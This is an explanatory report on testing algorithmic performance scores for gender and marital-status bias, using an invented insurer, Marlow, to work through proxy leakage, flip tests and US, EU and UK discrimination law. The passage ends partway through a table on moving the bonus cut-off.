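With marital status, the correction averages the scores for a single man, a married man, a single woman and a married woman. At a firm like Marlow, where marriage raised men's ratings and lowered women's, the model also needs its separate term for married women, or the correction would have nothing to average out.

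The method treats the 0.5 penalty for leave as correct, so if managers punish leave more than the work justifies, the scores will too. If managers take off 0.8 when a woman takes leave and 0.2 when a man does, averaging will take 0.5 off everyone who took leave, and the men will lose more than their managers took off. The correction also removes real differences along with bias. If women at some firm did better work than the other features captured, and managers rated them accordingly, the correction would erase that lead.

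### How to measure leakage

Leakage is the extent to which the remaining features reveal the deleted attribute. To measure it, Marlow would train a second model to predict gender from the same features the performance model uses, and test it on handlers left out of the training. With leave as the only feature, its best strategy is to guess "woman" for everyone who took leave and "man" for everyone else. This is right for 240 of the 400 handlers, or 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

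Marital status needs its own test. If 280 of the 400 handlers are married, the benchmark is 70%, the accuracy of guessing "married" for everyone. A third test should try to predict all four combinations of gender and marital status, because a long leave and a health plan that covers a spouse may together identify married women better than either does alone. The second model should also be at least as flexible as the performance model, because a large decision tree might predict gender even if a simple formula fails to.

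Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, note that such a test shows the potential for proxy discrimination, not its extent. The other features can reveal gender perfectly without causing proxy discrimination, provided the ratings don't depend on gender once those features are known. In that case, according to *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025), deleting the attribute and averaging it out give identical results. Marlow therefore needs to know the weight on gender as well as R². Multiplying the weight (0.2) by R² (0.048) gives the leak through the other features, about 0.01.

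In another test, Marlow fits the ratings with and without the gender column and checks which weights change. The weight on leave moves from −0.50 to −0.55, which identifies leave as the proxy. In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a similar test for insurers, with race in place of gender. Any non-traditional feature whose weight shifted would count as evidence of possible unfair discrimination.

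Marlow must run this comparison on the managers' ratings, not on the model's own scores. Once gender is deleted, the score is an exact function of leave, so adding gender to a regression of the scores changes nothing and the model appears not to use gender. But outsiders usually see the output and only some of the inputs, so they may find a shift in the scores themselves.

Huang and Hooker tested for that shift in premiums quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula for the margin of error flagged none of the insurers, but it treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same premiums. With a corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to count as a violation for 16. The data were averages by postal area and race was inferred, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as proof against any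 one insurer. An employer's auditor could also make the mistake of using the usual formula, since a performance model, like a pricing model, normally returns the same output for the same inputs.

Features can also reveal gender or marital status in combination. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson therefore look for any part of a model, including a combination of features, that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the output. *Equal treatment*, a measure proposed in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), tests whether the features' contributions to each prediction are related to the attribute. Predicting gender from the raw file instead could raise a false alarm because of a column that the performance model ignores.

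### Experiments on real data

Pope and Sydnor tried their method on records from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US system that predicts which newly unemployed people are likely to use up their benefits and sends them to job-search help. They report that the method removed proxy effects while keeping predictions accurate, compared with banning the contentious features. This agrees with the Marlow arithmetic, though the model predicted unemployment rather than a manager's opinion.

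Emmanuel and Mitrofanova (2022), in *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms in Demography*, tested a different remedy on Russian survey data. One of the outcomes was a person's first employment, and the sensitive features included gender and first partnership. They trained several models that each left out one sensitive feature, plus one that left out all of them, and averaged the predictions. The averaged predictions relied less on the sensitive features and were at least as accurate as before.

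Emmanuel and Mitrofanova judged how much a model relied on sensitive features by how prominently those features figured in explanations of its predictions. They acknowledge that correlated features can preserve the bias when an analyst simply removes the sensitive ones, but their check was not designed to detect this. An employer that used it could see gender fall in the ranking of features without noticing that leave, which can act as a proxy for gender, had risen.

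The effects of deletion alone vary. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested it on four policy problems, none of them about employment. Deleting the attribute somewhat reduced disparities in predictions about school crowdfunding and student outcomes, but changed nothing in a housing safety model. In a model of jail inmates' mental health, deleting race made the predictions slightly less fair on average, possibly because a model with access to the attribute can learn patterns specific to the smaller group and so make fewer mistakes about its members.

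A model can reduce a bias without eliminating it. Huang and Hooker cite work on microloans by Hu and colleagues, who found that algorithms trained on biased human decisions, with no fairness correction, reproduced only part of the bias. Removing the bias from the training data helped more. At Marlow, too, deleting the column cuts the gap from 0.30 to 0.11, so it still helps an employer that can do nothing else.

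### Must a model see gender to avoid using it?

Žliobaitė and Custers argue that the gender column must be available, at least during training. Without it, Marlow's software finds a single penalty of 0.55 for leave. Nobody can tell from the remaining data that 0.05 of this is due to gender, so nobody can remove that part. With the column, the software can estimate the two penalties separately, and the employer can then discard the one for gender. The finished model doesn't need the gender of the person it scores.

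Pope and Sydnor's method uses gender in training but not in scoring, so a man and a woman with the same record get the same score, as they do after deletion. This answers the most intuitive objection, that a fair employer should not look at gender at all. The method differs from deletion only in how much it penalizes leave.

Removing the proxies along with the attribute, as some critics prefer, can leave a model with few useful inputs. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, studied algorithms that help decide which defendants in New York City to detain before trial. They found that all the commonly used inputs were highly correlated with race, so a ban on correlated features would have left almost nothing to predict with. Two algorithms that kept the inputs but statistically removed their proxy effects substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained,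 compared with the usual algorithms. The problem may be less extreme in HR files, but hours, leave, tenure and pay all tend to differ between men and women, so an employer that banned every correlated feature would soon face it too.

Privacy is a more serious objection, since an employer that collects sensitive data to prevent discrimination could also leak or misuse it. IAPP's *Using sensitive data to prevent AI discrimination* explains that European data protection law in principle bans the use of data on ethnicity, religion or sexual preference, so a company may be unable to check its own system for bias. The objection is weaker for gender and marital status. As of December 2026, neither is on the EU's list of specially protected data, and most employers already hold both for payroll and benefits, although a spouse's name can reveal a worker's sexual orientation. An employer can also restrict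 the columns to the people who train and test the model, so that the managers who use the scores don't see them.

Guessing a missing attribute is a poor substitute for recording it. An employer without marital status on file might guess it from age and benefits, then check whether its scores are related to the guesses. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that scores can be unrelated to a guessed attribute and still be related to the true one, because the disparity can lie among the people whose attribute was guessed wrong.

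There is also a legal objection in the United States. *Affirmative Algorithms* (Ho and Xiang, 2020) warns that courts may treat corrections that take race into account as unlawful affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms* replies that many race-aware designs do not discriminate against anyone.

In *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, Zezulka and Genin (2024) simulated policies that assign unemployed people to job programmes based on their predicted risk of long-term unemployment. They used the records of about 100,000 unemployed people in Switzerland, among whom 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men stayed unemployed long-term. Some policies required the predictions to meet a fairness standard, such as an equal distribution of predicted risk for men and women. These policies targeted help less effectively than those without such a standard,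 and did less to reduce both long-term unemployment and the gap between women and men.

One likely reason is that women's higher predicted risk had given them more access to help, and equal predictions took some of it away. With a bonus, by contrast, a lower score means less money, so raising women's scores would narrow the gap in pay. Zezulka and Genin did not test deleting gender, but their result suggests that no correction should be judged by the scores alone. Marlow would have to work out who gets the bonus before and after the change.

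On balance, Žliobaitė and Custers have the stronger argument when an employer already holds the data. Deletion works nearly as well as Pope and Sydnor's method when the remaining features reveal little about gender, as in the Marlow example, where the two differ by only 0.01. But Marlow can find out how much those features reveal only by running a leakage test, which requires the gender column it was going to delete.

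## May an employer use gender or marital status directly in a score?

As of December 2026, an employer in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain may not raise or lower a worker's score because of their sex, even if sex predicts performance accurately. Marital status has weaker protection. US federal law lets a private employer use it as long as it counts the same way for men and women, but at least 21 states forbid it. EU law has no general rule on marital status, and British law protects married workers but not single ones.

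### Sex and accurate averages

In the United States, Title VII applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2008), prohibits discriminating against any individual in pay or other terms of employment because of sex. The provision does not mention statistical prediction, but the Supreme Court has ruled on such prediction in two cases about pensions.

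The first was the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's Department of Water and Power had about 2,000 female and 10,000 male employees. The department calculated from mortality tables and its own records that the women would live a few years longer on average and so collect more in pension payments. It therefore made women pay 14.84% more into the pension fund than comparable men, which reduced their take-home pay.

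The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that women live longer on average but still ruled against the Department. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that many of these women would die no later than the average man. Those women had received smaller paychecks because of their sex and would get nothing in return. The Department argued that it had charged for longevity and not for sex, but it had estimated longevity from sex alone. It also argued that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The Court replied that all group insurance involves subsidies, such as healthy members subsidizing sick ones. The Department could not rely on the higher cost of women's pensions either, because Title VII has no defence based on cost.

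In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court also found it unlawful to pay women smaller retirement benefits than men who had contributed the same amount. Arizona let its employees choose among several insurers, but all of them paid women less per month. Nathalie Norris, a state employee, would have received $320 a month for life, while a man who had invested the same sum would have received $354, according to Education Week (1983). The Court ruled that benefits from all later contributions must be calculated without regard to sex.

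Arizona argued that the insurers had set the terms, but the majority held the state responsible because it had chosen the insurers and offered their plans to its staff. An employer that buys a scoring model that includes gender as a variable is in much the same position, and may not avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor.

These rulings apply to a performance score even if gender is a valid predictor. Suppose the managers at Marlow, the invented insurer, are fair after all, and women's work is 0.2 points worse on average for a reason the other features don't capture. The formula's 0.2-point penalty for women would then be accurate on average, but it would also lower the scores of women who outperform most men, just as Los Angeles took extra contributions from women who would die young.

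In *Manhart*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that individual performance, like individual risk, "may not be predicted by resort to classifications proscribed by Title VII". The case was about pensions, so the remark about performance was not needed to decide it and is not strictly binding, but it follows directly from the reasoning that decided the case.

Chief Justice Warren Burger disagreed with the majority in *Manhart*. He argued that nobody can tell in advance when a particular employee will die, so an employer that has to plan for pensions should be free to use reliable statistics about groups. He accepted that an employer could not refuse women jobs involving heavy labour just because women are weaker on average, since an individual woman can prove that she is strong enough.

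Burger's argument lost, and it would not help most employers that score performance. An employer can check how well a claims handler does her work, as it can with heavy labour, but it cannot check how long she will live. A forecast of next year's performance is a harder case, since nobody can check it today. But Marlow could wait a year and base the claims handler's bonus on what she actually did, while a pension fund must collect contributions before its members die.

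In both pension cases, the Court spared employers retroactive liability, partly because they could reasonably have believed their plans were lawful. An employer that includes a gender term in a score today would find it hard to claim the same belief.

### The but-for test and the flip test

To win a disparate treatment case, a worker has to connect the employer's decision to her sex. The usual standard is but-for causation, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020) describes as a test that changes one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. In that case, three employers had each fired a worker for being gay or transgender. The Court ruled for the workers because an employer that fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, would have kept him if he had been a woman.

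An employer can be liable even if sex was not the only or main cause of its decision. If Marlow denies a woman a bonus because of both her error rate and her sex, it can't avoid liability by pointing to her errors when a man with the same error rate would have got the bonus.

In a flip test, an analyst takes a worker's record, changes the gender field from "woman" to "man", leaves everything else alone and runs the model again. This is easy to do with a model but impossible with a human manager's decision. For the score, at least, it lets the analyst answer almost literally the question in *Bostock* of whether changing the worker's sex would have changed the outcome.

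At Marlow, the flip raises every woman's score by 0.2. Whether it changes her pay depends on how Marlow sets the bonus. If the bonus is proportional to the score, every woman loses some money because of her sex. If Marlow pays a fixed bonus for scores of 4.0 or more, the flip changes the outcome only for women who score between 3.8 and 4.0. With an average score of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, that is about 16 of Marlow's 200 women. Another 16 or so get the bonus despite the penalty, and the remaining 168 would miss it even with the extra 0.2.

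Those 168 women may still have a claim. In 1991 Congress amended Title VII to give workers a second way to prove discrimination. They need only show that sex was a ["motivating factor"](U.S. Code (2011)) in an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it.

Under this provision of the U.S. Code, a formula with a gender term is by itself strong evidence of discrimination. But if Marlow proves that a woman would have missed the bonus anyway, a court can't award her damages or back pay. It can still order Marlow to stop using the term and to pay her lawyers' fees.

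A lower score that affects nothing else is a harder case. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker must show some harm to the terms of her employment, though the harm need not be significant. A lower score would probably meet that standard if a manager reads it before deciding on promotions, but it might not if nobody uses it.

### What a flip test can miss

An analyst should check how gender affects each worker's score, not only the average effect. Suppose a decision tree subtracts 0.3 points from the scores of women who took leave and adds 0.3 to the scores of an equal number of women who did not. The average effect of switching the recorded gender is zero, but the model has changed each woman's score because of her sex. In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave a similar example of an employer that fires Hannah for being insufficiently feminine and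 Bob for being insufficiently masculine. The employer may treat men and women equally as groups, but both firings break the law.

The test also doesn't detect proxies. If Marlow deletes the gender column, flipping a worker's gender can't change any score, but the penalty for leave still contains a little of the old penalty for being a woman. A challenge to the leave penalty would normally be a disparate impact claim, but it would be a disparate treatment claim if Marlow had chosen leave as a feature in order to lower women's scores. Pope and Sydnor's method, which trains the model with gender and then enters the workforce average for everyone, also passes the flip test.

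It isn't always obvious what "everything else" should include. In his *Bostock* dissent, according to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*, Justice Samuel Alito objected that a man and a woman who are both attracted to men differ in sexual orientation as well as sex, so the majority had changed two things at once. The same problem comes up when a personnel file records a spouse's gender. If the analyst changes a married man's gender to female and leaves "spouse: female" alone, the new record describes a woman with a wife. Under the majority's reasoning, that is the right comparison, and a lower score for her would be evidence of sex discrimination.

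Maternity leave is harder to test this way. Changing the recorded sex of a woman who took it produces a man on maternity leave. The model's training data include no such record, so its score for him may be close to arbitrary. This comparison is legally unnecessary because Title VII has, since 1978, defined sex discrimination to include discrimination because of pregnancy or childbirth. The analyst should instead change the type of leave and check whether Marlow's model penalizes maternity leave more than other medical leave of the same length.

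### Does it matter that nobody intended the penalty?

Disparate treatment has to be intentional. Nobody at Marlow decided to penalize women, so an employer in its position might argue that it did not intend to discriminate.

The argument is weak if the employer knew that gender was an input, because the employer only has to intend to use sex, not to cause harm. Los Angeles had no hostility towards women either, and the Court held that the city's reasons for using sex made no difference. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Court repeated that a policy that openly classifies workers by sex is disparate treatment even if the motive is benign.

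The argument is stronger if the employer didn't know that the score used gender, for instance because a vendor's software had loaded the whole personnel file. The employers in *Manhart*, *Norris* and *Bostock* all acted knowingly, so these cases don't settle the point. But an employer can lose this excuse quickly, because continuing to use the scores looks like a choice once a flip test has shown it that gender changes them.

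### The occupational-qualification exception

Title VII lets an employer hire and employ people on the basis of sex where sex is a bona fide occupational qualification reasonably necessary to the normal operation of the business. Casting a woman in a female role is the standard example. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court called the exception extremely narrow but applied it to guards in Alabama's violent and understaffed maximum-security prisons for men.

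In *Johnson Controls*, a battery maker had excluded fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead. The Court held that the exception did not apply because a qualification must relate to the worker's ability to do the job, and fertile women made batteries as well as anyone else. The company's concern for their future children was unrelated to that ability.

The exception is almost useless to an employer that scores performance, because it concerns who can hold a job, while a score compares people who already hold it. If sex were a qualification for a job, everyone in it would be the same sex, and a gender term would add the same amount to every score. If both men and women hold the job, the employer has already accepted that both can do it. Taking 0.2 points off the women's scores would then mean judging individual women by an average for women, which *Manhart* does not allow.

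### Claims by men

A gender term can also work against men. In the field studies that Roth, Purvis and Bobko collected, women received slightly higher ratings than men, so a model trained on typical ratings might well subtract points from men's scores. Title VII treats this the same way as a term that works against women. Until recently, some courts held plaintiffs from majority groups to a higher standard.

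On June 5, 2025, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the requirement that majority-group plaintiffs show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer is the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and then her own post to a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her case because she had not shown such circumstances. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026), five federal appeals circuits had used the requirement.

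The ruling matters to men, although Ames was a woman. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in a concurring opinion that most courts that used the rule seemed to apply it only to white and male plaintiffs (reprinted in FindLaw, 2025). He also pointed out that it is hard to say who is in the majority. Women outnumber men in the United States as a whole and in nursing, but not in construction.

The ruling helps most when a worker can't see the formula. When there is no direct evidence of discrimination, courts usually follow a three-step procedure from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). A man at Marlow would first show that he was qualified for a bonus but was refused one, while a comparable woman received one. Marlow would then have to give a lawful reason, such as his low score. Finally, he could argue that this reason was a pretext, and a flip test showing that he would have scored higher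 as a woman would be excellent evidence. *Ames* removes an extra requirement only at the first step, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling does not make such claims more likely to succeed at trial.

If he can obtain the formula and it contains a term that lowers men's scores, he has direct evidence and may not need the procedure. The same would be true if the formula added points to women's scores, even if the employer added them to make up for rater bias.

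### Marital status in US law

Title VII covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but not marital status. Congress has protected marital status elsewhere, for instance in lending through the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, but never in private employment. Title VII therefore does not prohibit a private employer from adding 0.1 to the score of every married worker.

Federal agencies may not use marital status directly in a performance score. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 forbids them to discriminate on the basis of marital status in personnel actions, which include performance evaluations and decisions about pay and awards.

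As of December 2026, at least 21 states and the District of Columbia also go further than Title VII by covering marital status in their employment discrimination statutes. The states are Alaska, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, Michigan, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, North Dakota, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Wisconsin. Colorado was the most recent to add marital status, in 2023. Single workers in these states generally have the same protection as married ones, so the extra 0.1 for married staff would be unlawful there. New Mexico has a narrower rule about "spousal affiliation".

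States define marital status differently. In a 1980 case about a Pizza Hut employee who worked under her husband, New York's highest court held that the term covers whether a person is married but not whom the person is married to. Minnesota's statute also covers a spouse's identity, situation, actions and beliefs. Scoring workers on whether their spouse works for a competitor could therefore be lawful in New York but unlawful in Minnesota.

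The closest case to predictive scoring comes from New Jersey. A rescue squad dismissed Robert Smith, a supervisor who was separating from his wife, a colleague, after his boss predicted an ugly divorce. In *Smith v. Millville Rescue Squad* (2016), the state's Supreme Court held that the law protects people who are separating or divorcing, and that an employer may not act on stereotypes about how a divorce will affect someone's work. The employer may still respond to actual poor work. A model that lowers a worker's score because divorced colleagues did badly would also be predicting performance from marital status, though with more data than Smith's boss had.

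### When marriage counts differently for men and women

Even in states without such a law, an employer can't use marital status against one sex only. This is sex-plus discrimination, which the Supreme Court first dealt with in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971). The company refused to consider Ida Phillips for a job because she had young children, although it hired men with children of the same age. It argued that it rejected her because of motherhood, not sex, and that it hired more women than men for the job. The Court recalled in *Bostock* that neither argument worked, because sex was still part of the reason for rejecting her.

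A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to marriage the same year. In *Sprogis v. United Air Lines*, it ruled against an airline that dismissed stewardesses who married but had no such rule for men.

Suppose again that Marlow's model has learned to add 0.1 for married men and subtract 0.1 for married women. Testing it requires changing gender and marital status separately. Changing only a married woman's gender raises her score by 0.2, which is evidence of sex discrimination under Title VII. Changing only her marital status raises it by 0.1, which is evidence of marital-status discrimination under the state laws. Changing an unmarried woman's gender has no effect, so a test on unmarried staff alone would miss the problem.

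In *Phillips*, the Court suggested that the occupational-qualification exception might arguably apply if family duties were demonstrably more relevant to job performance for women than for men. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that this invited employers to rely on stereotypes. After *Manhart* and *Johnson Controls*, it would be a mistake for employers to treat the suggestion as permission to use a model that counts marriage or children against women only, even if the model is accurate, because a difference in averages does not show that any particular married woman is unable to do the job.

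### EU law

EU law reaches the same result as Title VII on sex. Directive 2006/54 forbids direct discrimination on grounds of sex. Its exception for genuine occupational requirements applies only to access to employment and the training that leads to it, so it does not cover scoring people already in the job.

The EU's best-known case on whether accurate group averages can justify unequal treatment is *Test-Achats* (2011), brought by a Belgian consumer association over insurance premiums. A directive on goods and services required insurers to charge men and women equally, but let member states allow differences based on accurate actuarial data. The Court of Justice struck down this exception with effect from December 21, 2012. Its reasoning was narrower than that in *Manhart*. It held that an exception without a time limit could have indefinitely postponed the directive's own goal of equal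 premiums.

*Test-Achats* therefore does not decide whether an employer may use gender to predict performance. The Court had come closer to that question in *Lindorfer v Council* (2007), about an EU official who transferred her pension rights and received fewer years of credit than a man would have, because women live longer. The Court found this discriminatory. Directive 2006/54 still lets some workplace pension schemes pay men and women different benefits for actuarial reasons, a practice that *Norris* forbids in the United States. That exception covers only pensions, so it does not support using gender in a performance score.

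*Thibault* (1998) dealt directly with performance assessment. A French social insurance fund assessed only employees who had been present for at least six months of the year. Evelyne Thibault missed the threshold because of maternity leave, so she lost the assessment and a chance of promotion. The Court of Justice held that EU law forbids this. An employer that leaves a new mother without a score, or gives her a default one, could break the same rule.

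EU employment directives do not list marital status as a protected characteristic, but a rule based on it can still discriminate on a ground they do protect. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave a bonus and extra leave to employees who married, at a time when same-sex couples could not marry. The Court of Justice treated this as discrimination based on sexual orientation. National laws often go further. Ireland, for example, protects "civil status", which includes being single, married, separated, divorced or widowed, and France protects "family situation".

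### The UK Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, forbids direct sex discrimination, and an employer cannot justify it by showing that it served a good purpose. British courts use a but-for test much like the American one. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61, because women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled for him because he would have swum free if he had been a woman.

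An accurate generalization is no defence in Britain either. In 2004 the House of Lords heard a case about British immigration officers at Prague airport who questioned Roma travellers more closely because Roma were more likely to claim asylum. Baroness Hale explained that treating a person according to a stereotype about a group is direct discrimination even if the stereotype is true. The case was about race, but the definition of direct discrimination works the same way for sex.

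The Act's protection for marital status covers only people who are married or in a civil partnership, not those who are single, engaged, divorced or widowed. An employer therefore breaks the law if it takes 0.1 off married workers' scores. It may take 0.1 off single workers' scores, unless it does so for one sex only or the rule indirectly discriminates on some other ground.

The protection is narrow even for married people. In *Ellis v Bacon* (2023), a managing director sided with a shareholder in a marital dispute and treated the shareholder's wife, a fellow director, badly. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was not marriage discrimination, because the reason was whom she was married to, not that she was married. An employer whose model uses a plain "married" field cannot rely on this distinction, since the field records nothing about the spouse.

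The table gives the position as of December 2026.

| Law | Gender changes the score | Marital status changes the score | Marital status counts for one sex only |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: Title VII | Unlawful | Lawful | Unlawful |
| US: federal civil service | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| US: at least 21 states and Washington, D.C. | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| EU | Unlawful | No general EU rule; some national laws forbid it | Unlawful |
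| Great Britain: Equality Act | Unlawful | Unlawful if it hurts married people or civil partners; generally lawful if it hurts single people | Unlawful |

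## How is a performance score tested for disparate impact?

A performance score that ignores gender can still leave women with far fewer bonuses than men. To find out whether it does, an analyst compares how often each group gets the bonus, or how high each group scores, and checks whether the difference could be due to chance. The usual tests can give different results on the same data, and an employer can change the result of some of them just by moving the cut-off for the bonus.

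### Where the doctrine comes from

Disparate impact entered US law through the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for jobs that it had previously given only to white workers. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers. The company had never studied whether either requirement predicted good work, and employees who met neither were doing well in the same departments.

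The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Duke Power, although the lower courts had found no intention to discriminate and the company was paying two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted a high-school education. Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intentions do not excuse requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job.

*Griggs* was about diplomas and tests, but a performance score often rests on managers' opinions. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to such opinions. Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, had applied for four promotions, and each went to a white colleague. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria, so supervisors used their own judgement. All eight justices who took part agreed that a worker can challenge such a system for its effects.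 Otherwise, the Court noted, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding a brief interview to a test. By the same reasoning, an employer can't protect a score from challenge by letting managers make the final decision.

The justices disagreed about who has to prove what. A year later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and that the workers then had to persuade the court that the justification was wrong. Congress changed this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, once the worker has proved that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact, the employer must prove business necessity, not just produce evidence of it. The employer can also defeat the claim by proving that the practice does not cause the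 disparity. A worker who relies on a less discriminatory alternative must show that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The statute generally requires a worker to show that a "particular employment practice" causes the gap. If a model has 60 features and a manager adjusts the result, she may be unable to tell which part is responsible. She can challenge the whole decision process as one practice, but only if she shows the court that its elements can't be separated for analysis. A model whose features interact is more likely to meet this condition than a weighted sum, because an analyst can work out how much each feature of a weighted sum contributes to the gap.

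Title VII does not cover marital status, so a worker can't use it to challenge a score that disadvantages married staff in general. She may be able to use it if the score disadvantages married women.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known test is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact, which the Guidelines call adverse impact (EEOC, 2024).

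Marlow, the invented insurer, has deleted gender and marital status from its model and pays a fixed bonus to everyone who scores at least 3.76. Half of its 200 men and half of its 200 women are married. The bonus goes to 34 of the 100 married men, 26 of the 100 single men, 14 of the 100 married women and 30 of the 100 single women. That makes 60 men and 44 women, so the impact ratio for women is:

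impact ratio = (44 / 200) / (60 / 200) = 0.22 / 0.30 = 0.73

This ratio is below 0.8, so the four-fifths rule indicates disparate impact. Married staff received 48 bonuses and single staff 56, a ratio of 0.86, which is above the threshold.

The rule is only a starting point. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines calls it a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and the plurality in *Watson* noted that courts had given it no more weight than that. The EEOC lists performance evaluations among the covered procedures, but its examples of employment decisions are hiring, promotion, demotion, dismissal and the like. Applying the rule to a bonus therefore extends it by analogy.

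Under the Guidelines, employers should also keep records of how their procedures affect each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The records need not cover marital status. If an employer has no such records and employs unusually few members of a group, the agencies may infer a disparate impact. If a procedure has a disparate impact, the employer is expected to validate it, for instance with data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. Ranking people by score may require stronger evidence than setting a pass mark.

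The agencies normally look at the final decisions first. If these show no disparity, the agencies usually leave the individual steps alone, a policy known as the bottom-line rule. Courts do not follow it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test excluded a larger share of Black candidates for supervisor than of white candidates, but the state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates overall. The Supreme Court let the Black employees who had failed the test sue. If Marlow's managers gave women extra bonuses to even up the totals, a woman who missed out because of her score could still challenge the score.

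According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the EEOC has proposed withdrawing the Guidelines, but statistical comparisons will probably remain central to employment lawsuits.

### Could the gap be chance?

The impact ratio takes no account of how many people are behind it. The two-proportion z-test does. It divides the difference between two groups' rates by the amount that such a difference typically varies by chance:

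z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' bonus rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and p is the rate for both groups together. At Marlow, 104 of 400 people got the bonus, so p is 0.26:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / √[0.26 × 0.74 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.08 / 0.044 = 1.8

If gender made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Statisticians usually call a result significant when that figure is below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96. The gap at Marlow therefore fails the four-fifths rule but is not statistically significant under the z-test.

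| Comparison | Bonus rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 22% and 30% | 0.73 | 1.8 |
| Married and single staff | 24% and 28% | 0.86 | 0.9 |
| Married women and married men | 14% and 34% | 0.41 | 3.3 |
| Single men and single women | 26% and 30% | 0.87 | 0.6 |

Courts often express z as a number of standard deviations. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court remarked that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that chance was the cause. The plurality in *Watson* refused to make any particular number a rule for employment cases, so a claim with a z of 1.8 does not automatically fail.

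The two tests disagree mostly because of the size of the workforce. With the same bonus rates, Marlow's impact ratio would be 0.73 whether it had 100 staff or 4,000, but z would be 0.9 with 100 staff and 5.8 with 4,000. At very large firms, the tests disagree in the opposite direction. If 30% of 10,000 men and 28% of 10,000 women get a bonus, the ratio passes easily at 0.93, but z is 3.1, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

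Under the Guidelines, a ratio above 0.8 can still indicate disparate impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.8 may not if the numbers are small. The EEOC gives the example of an employer that selects three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, but if the employer drew four names at random from these 30 people, it would pick at most one woman 59% of the time. The z formula is unreliable with numbers this small, so an analyst should calculate such probabilities directly, as Fisher's exact test does.

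The EEOC also checks whether one different choice would reverse the result. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and three of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75, but giving one of the white applicants' jobs to a Black applicant would make the Black hiring rate higher. Reversing Marlow's gap would require moving nine bonuses from men to women, although moving three would lift the ratio above 0.8.

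The EEOC's reason for not relying on the z-test alone is that in a small workforce even a large real difference will probably not be statistically significant. This is a good reason to keep the ratio, and it applies to most employers. Marlow's z of 1.8 means that the difference in its bonuses could be due to chance, but the score may still treat women and men differently. The 95% margin of error around the ratio runs from about 0.52 to 1.03, so the score could be nearly halving women's chances of a bonus or not affecting them at all. Data from another year of bonuses would narrow the range, and the Guidelines let the agencies consider evidence from a longer period.

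### Moving the cut-off

Marlow could change these results by moving the bonus cut-off, without changing anyone's score. Suppose that men's scores average 3.5 and women's 3.375, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the approximate number of bonuses at five cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Men with a bonus (of 200) | Women with a bonus (of 200) | Impact ratio | z |
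|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 168 | 155 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
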